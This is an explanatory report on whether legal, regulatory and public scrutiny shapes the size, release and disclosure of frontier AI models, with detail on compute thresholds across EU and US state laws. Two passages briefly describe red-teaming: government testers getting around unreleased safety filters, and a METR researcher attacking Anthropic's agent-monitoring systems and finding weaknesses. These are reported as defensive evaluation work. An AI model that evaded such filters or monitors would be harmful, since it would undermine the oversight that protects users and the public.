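# Does scrutiny of large AI models change their size, release and disclosure?

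## What developers decide and who scrutinises them

A large AI model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text, images or other data to do many different tasks, such as answering questions, writing software and analysing documents. A few companies build the most capable ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. As their models have spread, outsiders have begun to watch these companies closely. Legislators write laws for them, regulators question them, claimants sue them, journalists report their mistakes and university researchers rank them. Scrutiny here means any outside attention of this kind that can have consequences for the developer.

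Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether scrutiny changes what developers do. A company that trains a smaller model the year after a law takes effect may be avoiding the law or saving money, or it may have found a method that needs less computation.

### Scale, release and disclosure

Developers decide a model's scale, how to release it and what to disclose about it, and they usually decide scale first. A large model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set those strengths are the model's parameters, or weights. A modern model has billions or trillions of them, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. The network learns from training data by adjusting its parameters to reduce its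 mistakes. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this learning takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication.

A standard approximation for text models ties the quantities together:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. For each token in training, a network performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, slightly above the 10^25 at which European Union law presumes that a model needs extra oversight. Some networks use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in this calculation.

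The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which uses a database from the research group Epoch AI. The highest estimate in the database is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

Release is the decision about who may use a finished model, on what terms and in which countries. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. Four options matter most for large developers. With open weights, the developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run the model. With paid access, the parameters stay on the developer's servers and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. A developer can also limit access to selected partners, or keep the model for internal deployment,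 in which only its own staff can use it.

An important consideration in releasing a model's weights is that the developer cannot recall copies people have already made, whereas it can fix a fault in a closed model for every user at once. Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove safeguards much more easily from open weights. But open weights also let outside researchers examine a model, and let people adapt it to a neglected language or run it on private data without sending that data to anyone. Developers have tried to get some of the benefits of both approaches by releasing models in stages. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. Stability AI also tried a staged release in 2022, first offering access to its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, but Solaiman recounts that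 the weights leaked 12 days later.

Disclosure is what the developer tells others about the model. A technical report describes how the company built the model. A system card, also called a model card, accompanies the model's release and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. An incident report describes something that went wrong. Some disclosures are public, and others go only to a government. California, for example, requires large developers to send it quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

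People often run disclosure and release together, though Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, are right to keep them apart. A company can give away a model's weights and say nothing about the data behind them. It can also describe a model that nobody outside may use. Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a jump in its ability to carry out cyberattacks, before releasing it, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

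### Who watches, and with what powers

Legislatures can create duties for a whole industry. The European Union has done so with its AI Act and California with a 2025 law, SB 53. New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to California's. All of these laws use training compute to help decide which models count as large. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Californian approach as a division of labour in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims. A failed bill can also have consequences. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, and the expert report he requested that month first set out the approach that SB 53 later took.

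Regulators apply the laws and, depending on the statute, can demand documents, open investigations and impose fines. Governments also run institutes that have tested AI systems with developers' cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes access to unpublished versions of the filters that block harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues report that the government testers found ways around the filters and that their findings were used to strengthen safeguards.

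Courts can award damages and force a company to hand over documents it would never have published. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of tobacco. Litigation exposed the manufacturers' own research into the harm from smoking, and a 1998 settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. But courts mostly act after the harm is done, and this settlement came decades after the first strong evidence that smoking was harmful.

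Journalists, campaigners and academics have no such powers, yet they are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm. They influence developers through customers, investors, voters and officials, who can penalise a company. Watchdog groups can complain to a regulator, and academics can publish rankings such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they reveal. Independent testers are in a weaker position because they need access to the model, and companies' terms of service often forbid the kind of probing that safety research involves. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection for such work. Outsiders can find a good deal when a company cooperates. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor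 its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

### Four routes from scrutiny to a decision

The clearest way for scrutiny to change what developers do is through a legal duty. Suppose a state requires every developer above a certain size to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A company that has never written one publishes it a week before the deadline. Such an effect should be limited to what the law covers. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that relying only on a threshold of 10^26 operations left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

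A developer can also respond to the same law by avoiding its duties. For example, if the duties begin at 10^26 operations, a company planning a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 could stop at 9 × 10^25. Its model need not be weaker as a result. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on how to govern models in use, lists four techniques that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified for reaching frontier capabilities below a compute threshold. A developer can refine a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, enlarge a model it has already trained, or let the finished model do more computation each time it answers. A firm can also avoid the law by moving to a place with looser rules.

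Concern for reputation can influence developers even without a law. For example, if a newspaper reports that a company has released a model without a system card and large customers ask why, the company might publish one within the month. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to improve their internal practices partly because they want to look "best in class", especially when a competitor has just shown that it does better. They also note that a company may attract unwanted attention by admitting how little its staff supervise its internal models, so concern for reputation can also lead it to publish less. The effect of greater reputational scrutiny on disclosure is therefore unpredictable.

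Finally, a developer may act in expectation of future rules. If a legislature is debating a bill that would require incident reports, one company might set up a reporting system before the vote, partly to avoid building one in a hurry and partly in the hope that legislators will copy its format. Another might bring a release forward to finish before the duties begin. Both companies would have changed their behaviour before the bill passed, and the changes may persist even if it fails.

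### Separating an effect from a coincidence

Each route should have observable effects, and researchers have four main ways to look for them. The most familiar is to compare developers' behaviour before and after a rule starts. If hardly any developers published safety frameworks before a duty to do so took effect and nearly all did afterwards, the duty is a good candidate for the cause. Researchers can check again if the rule lapses, because an effect that depended on it should fade. The US government created such a case when it rescinded the 2023 executive order that used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

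When developers act in anticipation of a law, the change comes before the official date and the law appears to have had no effect. Timing can also make a law appear to have caused a trend that was already under way. At growth of 4.3-fold a year, training compute rises tenfold in about 19 months, so almost any rule will seem to precede an increase in scale. Evidence of an effect has to come from a departure from the trend, and estimating the trend takes many more data points than one law provides.

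A legal threshold allows a sharper comparison, because models trained with just under 10^26 operations should resemble those just over it in most respects except their legal treatment. If developers are adjusting their training runs to avoid legal duties, there should be unusually many models just under the threshold and unusually few just over it. This pattern is called bunching, and economists use the same reasoning to study taxes.

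AI models are poorly suited to this test because there are few of them and their training compute is measured roughly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 14 to 16 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run at any one time. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of the models without one are the newest leading models. For the rest, Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives error margins from a factor of 3 in either direction for confident estimates to a factor of 31 for speculative ones. A speculative estimate of 5 × 10^25 is compatible with any value from about 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27, a range that includes both the European and the American thresholds. An apparent cluster could come from the estimating method, and errors this large could just as easily hide a real one.

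Comparing jurisdictions means asking whether the same company behaves differently where the rules differ. If a developer launches a model in the United States in March and in the European Union in September, the AI Act might explain the delay, but so might privacy law, translation or a shortage of servers in Europe. A comparison can also miss a real effect, and this error is harder to spot. A company that writes a system card to satisfy California will probably publish the same card everywhere, because a second version is extra work. A comparison between California and Japan would then find no difference, even though the Californian law had changed what readers in both places could see.

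The remaining evidence is what developers said when they made their decisions. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text before later refinement. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that he was "responding in kind" to OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's figures the month before. By that account, a competitor's example prompted the disclosure, not a regulator's request. Anthropic gave a reason closer to scrutiny for a different set of internal measurements. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents them as a way to give the public, third parties and governments a better view.

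Statements like these can establish which of two plausible motives was present, but they are weaker evidence of which one was decisive, and companies choose them with an audience in mind. Bommasani and colleagues recount that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with considerable accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. A stated reason deserves more weight when it is awkward for the speaker or comes from a document the company did not expect to publish.

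### Rival explanations

Five other causes, of which competition is the most widespread, could produce much of the behaviour that people credit to scrutiny. A developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, and publishing training details helps rivals copy the model. IT之家 reports that the large laboratories usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, and that McCandlish accepted a competitive disadvantage when he disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used less than 10^26 operations. If competition is the cause, developers should keep such details secret in countries with and without disclosure laws, and release dates should follow rivals' launches more closely than legislative calendars.

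Cost can limit the scale of models even without regulation. The cost of training leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and Bengio and colleagues cite a projection that the largest runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. Anthropic's total spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Larger models also cost more to run, because they need more operations for every word they produce, so a company with many users has a reason to prefer a smaller model. But there is no particular reason for budgets to run out at 10^26 operations, so cost alone should not produce a cluster of models just under a legal threshold.

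Algorithmic progress lets developers get more capability from the same amount of computation. Bengio and colleagues give projections that training efficiency will improve two- to sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take between 1.7 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 a year from now, so a developer's model could fall below the threshold without any effort to avoid it. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to algorithms. To test that explanation, researchers need a measure of capability that does not depend on compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides one by combining many tests into a single scale. Researchers can use it to check whether models below a threshold are weaker than those above it.

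Chip supply limits how much anyone can train or sell. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, which leaves them room to buy a larger share. But within a few years the top laboratories' growth may depend on how fast the world makes chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Demand for models' output already appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. A company short of capacity might cite safety as its reason for keeping a strong model to itself, or for opening it to a few partners first, even if the shortage alone would have been sufficient reason.

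Copyright lawsuits are a form of scrutiny, but they count as a rival explanation here because they concern who owns the training data, whereas most of the new AI laws concern what a model might do. Lawsuits also discourage disclosure. Lawmakers in California and the European Union want developers to describe their training data, but a developer that lists its sources may be giving evidence to the next claimant. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons for withholding such information, but note that withholding it can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed work. If developers are withholding information because of lawsuits, we would expect them to say less about their training data but keep publishing the results of their safety tests.

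## How laws decide which models count as large

Whether developers avoid a legal threshold depends partly on what the threshold counts. Since 2023, an American executive order, the European Union's AI Act, and laws in California, New York and Illinois have set thresholds for large AI models, all based on training compute. The European threshold is 10^25 operations and the American one is 10^26. The five measures also differ in which operations they count and what they require of developers above the threshold.

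### The five thresholds

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about the training, how they protected the model's weights and how the model had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

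The EU's AI Act sets two levels of obligation for developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the lower threshold at 10^23 training operations, for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer must also evaluate it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the lower level's documentation requirements, but they lose that exemption above 10^25.

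A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations or learning that it will. Companies reserve their computers well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

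California's SB 53 classifies developers as well as models. The text in *California SB 53* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data, for general use, with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer, and must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, a narrow class of serious failures. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. It must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk for each new frontier model, and report regularly to the state on the risks of internal use. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more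 than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law close to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it replaced a compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, which leaves $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and share the cost of running the scheme.

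Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the state House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It is the third state law to follow what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core template, and it adds a duty to hire independent auditors. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the duties start only in 2028.

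| Measure | Threshold (operations) | Dates | Main duties above the threshold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Signed October 2023; revoked January 2025 | Report training, security and safety-test results to the federal government | None in the order itself |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026; models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
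| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 | All frontier developers: report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days. Above $500 million in revenue: safety framework and risk summaries | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed December 2025; amended March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
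| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Signed July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also need a yearly independent audit | Civil penalties; no private right to sue |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in Europe, while California could ask a court for at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clauses in California and New York cover only large frontier developers. A well-funded company with few customers could therefore train a model with well over 10^26 operations, fail to publish the required report, and face no civil penalty under those clauses.

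Exceeding the threshold also has different legal effects in the three states and in Europe. In the three states, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model either falls under the law or does not. In Europe, exceeding it creates a presumption that a developer can try to rebut with evidence, such as test results, that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones. The European Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model safe, and the developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

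### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A law that applies only to powerful models needs a way to identify them, ideally before anyone can use them. Developers can measure capability directly with tests, but only once a model exists. They can estimate training compute beforehand, from the size of the planned network and the amount of data, or from the number of chips they have reserved.

The estimate is useful because compute predicts capability, at least roughly. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, in which a model's errors fall as its training compute rises. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, adds three practical advantages. A developer knows the figure before release. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out computing capacity, could in principle check it without seeing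 the developer's secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small companies and most university researchers.

The European Commission gives the simpler reason that compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in a single figure. Lawmakers who set separate limits for each would have to decide how to treat a small network trained on an enormous amount of text. But the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability and may consider test scores in future.

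### Counting the operations in a training run

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. In a dense network, every parameter is active for each token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their component networks, so only some of their parameters are active. The Commission's guidelines give the formula with total parameters, but only for dense models.

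Suppose a company trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

The model's training compute is almost ten times the European threshold and 4 per cent below the American one. If the model were a mixture of experts that used only 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training compute would be 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would then overstate the compute tenfold.

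Developers rarely stop there. After this first stage, called pretraining, they usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. If reinforcement learning takes another 10 per cent of the original compute, the dense model's total becomes

9.6 × 10^25 × 1.10 ≈ 1.06 × 10^26

and the model is a frontier model in all three states, because their laws count later training. The order of events matters too. A company could release the model at 9.6 × 10^25 operations and add the reinforcement learning six months later in an update. The first version would need no report under California's law, but the second would.

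Developers can also count operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. One of the European Commission's examples assumes chips that peak at 989 trillion operations per second and run at half that speed. At that rate, the 9.6 × 10^25 operations would take 25,000 chips about 90 days. That is 54 million chip-hours, or $108 million if a chip costs $2 an hour, which suggests that the American threshold can affect only a few companies.

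Neither method is exact. The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer documents its assumptions and believes the result is within 30 per cent of the true figure. With that margin, the true figure behind an estimate of 9.6 × 10^25 could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. The laws in California and New York don't specify a method or a margin, so a developer this close to 10^26 would have to decide for itself how carefully to count.

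### What goes into the total

California and New York use identical words to define training computation. Both count the first training run as well as any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that the developer later applies to the model. Illinois also counts the original run and later material modifications, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The European Commission applies a broader principle, that developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, but they may leave out some work, such as safety testing and failed experiments that informed the researchers but didn't improve the model.

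The state laws are less clear about what reinforcement learning includes. The model first generates attempts, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and the developer then uses some of those attempts to adjust the parameters. In the worked example, reinforcement learning took 9.6 × 10^24 operations. If generating 10 trillion tokens of attempts took 8 × 10^24 of them, a developer that counted only the adjustments would get a total of 9.76 × 10^25, which would put its model back under the American threshold. California's law does not specify whether generating the attempts counts. The Commission's general principle suggests that it does, although the principle excludes the training of separate models that score the attempts.

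Synthetic data raises a similar problem, because developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and generating that text takes computation. The Commission counts that computation unless the text is publicly accessible, even if the developer discards some of the text. If a company generates 100 answers and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The laws in California and New York do not mention synthetic data. A developer there could argue that generating data comes before training and is not part of it, while a regulator could answer that the training run could not have happened without the data.

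Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is a bigger gap. Training a student model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations, which is enough to make it a general-purpose model in Europe but is below both 10^25 and 10^26. Its teacher, however, may have taken 5 × 10^26 operations to train and may have passed on much of its ability. The Commission excludes the teacher's training from the student's total but counts the operations used to generate text for the student. If the teacher has a trillion active parameters and generates 5 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens, that alone adds 10^25 operations and puts the student over the European threshold for systemic-risk models. New York's original bill covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the legislature left that clause out of the amended law. California's law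 has no such clause either, and a student trained from scratch is hard to describe as a modification of its teacher.

The rules are firmer when a developer reuses an older model's parameters. If a company takes its own model, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and trains it for another 3 × 10^25, all the jurisdictions count the total as 1.1 × 10^26. The Commission also treats everything a developer does after a large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. This may include some distilled models, since the guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. California lets large developers decide when a frontier model has been "substantially modified" enough to need a new report, but they must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide.

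Under the Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies another company's model becomes its legal provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an original model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. In that case, the company must notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models, though some of these duties cover only its own changes. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk model.

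The Commission made the rule relative because each additional token takes more computation to train on in a larger model. As a result, a company could use 2 × 10^26 operations, twenty times the European threshold, to modify a model trained with 9 × 10^26 without becoming the provider, because the cutoff is a third of the original, or 3 × 10^26. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the criterion today. In California, the same company would probably be a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power "the person has used". A start-up that lightly adjusts someone else's frontier model probably would not be.

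None of these laws counts the computation a model uses to answer users. Some models now work through a problem at length before they reply, and they do better with more computation. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ a good deal in ability, depending on how long their developers let them run.

### The case against compute as a measure of risk

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he raised one of the main objections, that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Biology is the obvious example, and Biden's order addressed it with the separate threshold of 10^23. The three state laws have no equivalent threshold. The European guidelines would leave out many specialised models whatever their size, because a model that can do only a narrow set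 of tasks is not general-purpose.

Defenders of thresholds can reply that compute was only meant to select models for closer testing, and that the tests establish how dangerous those models are. This is a good answer for general-purpose models in Europe, where the Commission can designate a model that the threshold missed. It is weaker in the American states, whose agencies have no such power. California's law only encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents with models below the threshold.

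Algorithmic progress is a more serious problem because it affects the general-purpose models the thresholds were designed for. If training efficiency keeps improving two- to sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take between about 5 × 10^23 and 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. A fixed threshold will then miss models as capable as those it covers now. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations suggests that the problem is not just theoretical, whatever the company's reasons for staying below the threshold.

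Erben and colleagues accept that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. They attribute this to longer reasoning at the time of use, synthetic data, training methods in which a model learns from its own attempts, and frequent updates that blur the difference between a new model and an old one. They still regard compute as the best measure available before release, because the alternatives do worse on the other practical requirements. But they think regulators should stop using the threshold to track a fixed level of capability and instead use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time.

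By that standard, the American threshold is currently about right and the European one is too low. The American threshold of 10^26 operations is about a ninth of the estimated compute of GPT-6 Astra, the largest run in Epoch AI's database, and the European one is about a hundredth. The forecast is for 14 to 16 models within a factor of ten of the largest run, which would put the number of models above the American threshold within the range that Erben and colleagues recommend. The number will soon exceed that range, because at the recent rate of growth the American threshold will be a hundredth of the largest run in about 19 months.

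Much of this disagreement is about whether a model is dangerous because it is ahead of the others or because of what it can do. If new capabilities carry the most risk, because nobody has yet studied them or prepared defences, it makes sense to raise the threshold as models grow so that it keeps singling out the most advanced ones. If a model that helps someone build a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether it is the world's best or its fiftieth best, the threshold should stay where it is or fall as algorithms improve. The AI Act fits the first position, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. California's law is less consistent, because it defines catastrophic risk by a fixed number of casualties or dollars, but its yearly review is meant to keep the definition of a frontier model in step with the most advanced models.

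Outsiders may also struggle to verify compute, since about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no published figure. Erben and colleagues discuss several checks a regulator could use, including comparing the parameter-based estimate with the hardware-based one, monitoring large groups of chips, and relying on employees to alert it to false figures. California's law partly supports the last check by protecting employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents if they report violations.

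### Who may change the thresholds

The AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold, and add other indicators of capability, through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that does not require a new act of parliament. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. But in April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. The Commission can revise its counting rules more easily than the threshold because they are guidelines. They do not bind developers, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority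 to interpret the Act.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the legislature as the recipient, and only the legislature can change the law. The department must consider thresholds used elsewhere and follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. It must also consider how early a developer can tell whether the law will apply to it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check the result. Those criteria favour compute over most alternatives, so the department may find it easier to recommend a new compute threshold than a different measure.

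In New York, the RAISE Act sets the threshold in the statute. The office that administers the act can write rules to implement it and may consider additional reporting requirements. From 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report with any changes to the law it recommends. In Illinois, the emergency management agency is to issue guidance and prepare annual reports, in consultation with the attorney general.

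## Whether developers keep training runs below the legal thresholds

If developers limit their training runs to avoid legal duties, models should cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The largest runs should also have grown unusually fast after President Trump revoked the federal threshold in January 2025, and at least some companies should have cut back once California's threshold took effect in January 2026. There is too little public data to conclude much about clustering. The data on timing are more informative, and the largest developers have not changed their runs as they would if they were avoiding the thresholds.

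### Testing for a cluster below a threshold

Economists look for this kind of avoidance with the bunching test, which checks whether cases cluster just below a threshold. French labour law provides a well-known example. Many duties, such as sharing profits with staff, begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. Without those duties, the number of firms should fall gradually with size, so firms with 50 employees should be only slightly rarer than firms with 49. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen instead found a sharp drop at 50 and a cluster of firms just below it.

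To measure such an effect, researchers fit a smooth curve to the firms well away from the threshold and extend it across the gap to estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the rule. An excess just below the threshold and a similar shortfall just above it suggest that firms have moved from above to below, but they may have changed only how they count. When other economists compared the French headcounts with payroll records, they found a much smaller cluster in the payroll records, which suggests that some firms had under-reported their staff rather than stopped hiring. AI developers count their own operations, so a cluster below 10^26 could also be due to under-reporting.

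The French test works because there are hundreds of firms at each headcount. There are far fewer large AI models. The forecast of 14 to 16 models within a factor of ten of the largest run implies that about 15 now lie above 10^26. If these were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only one or two would fall between 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^26, and a similar number of models would fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26.

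Suppose those two bands contain three models in total. If no developer is avoiding the threshold, each model is about equally likely to be on either side of it, so all three will be below it about one time in eight. Complete avoidance would also put all three below it. Researchers would need at least five models, all below the threshold, before chance became an unlikely explanation (1 in 32).

Errors in the estimates weaken the test further. An estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is more than the width of the two bands together. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip as 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, and assumes that developers achieve 20 to 60 per cent of the peak. An outsider might know that a company had used 25,000 of these chips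 for 90 days, but not the number format or the share of peak speed, so the total could be anything from 3.8 × 10^25 to 2.3 × 10^26 operations.

More models are near the European threshold, but the database covers them less completely. Epoch AI includes notable models, such as those that set a record or have many users, and smaller models are less likely to qualify. In May 2025 it knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 operations, of which 156 were notable. The largest run is now about a hundred times the European threshold, so the database may omit many models near that threshold. An apparent gap or cluster there could reflect which models became well known.

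### Forecasts of how many models would cross

Another way to look for avoidance is to compare the number of models above a threshold with a forecast that ignores regulation. If the number is far lower than forecast, the law might be one reason. Epoch AI published such a forecast in May 2025. Its median projection was 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

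*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published a month earlier, counted about 30 models above the European threshold of 10^25 operations and two above the American threshold of 10^26. It forecast that by the end of 2028 there would be 103 to 306 models above the European threshold and 45 to 148 above the American one. Steady growth from the counts to the forecasts would give about 50 to 85 models above the European threshold in December 2026, and about 8 to 13 above the American one. The American range is less than half of Epoch AI's median for almost the same date.

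Current counts are too uncertain to show which forecast was better. A count from the database is too low because it misses models with no compute figure, but overestimates of other models' compute also push it up. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an undated explainer on state legislation, reports that California's thresholds capture only three models. That is well below Epoch AI's projection for 2026, but the explainer also gives a maximum fine ten times the one in the enacted law, so it deserves little weight.

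The size of the largest training run is easier to check. Epoch AI's median projection assumed that it would grow 4.6-fold a year. The first model the group estimated at over 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. At the projected rate, the largest run would have grown from exactly 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^27 by September 2026. The largest known run, GPT-6 Astra's, is estimated at 9.4 × 10^26, so growth has been at most about 4.1-fold a year. The threshold probably did not cause the shortfall, because a company already far above 10^26 escapes no duties by using 9 × 10^26 operations instead of 2 × 10^27.

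A low count would also be weak evidence that developers were avoiding the thresholds, because the forecasts vary widely. Epoch AI's conservative scenario has about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027, and its aggressive scenario has about 80. If a law halved the number of such models from 40 to 20, for example, the total would still be well within that range.

### What happened when the rules changed

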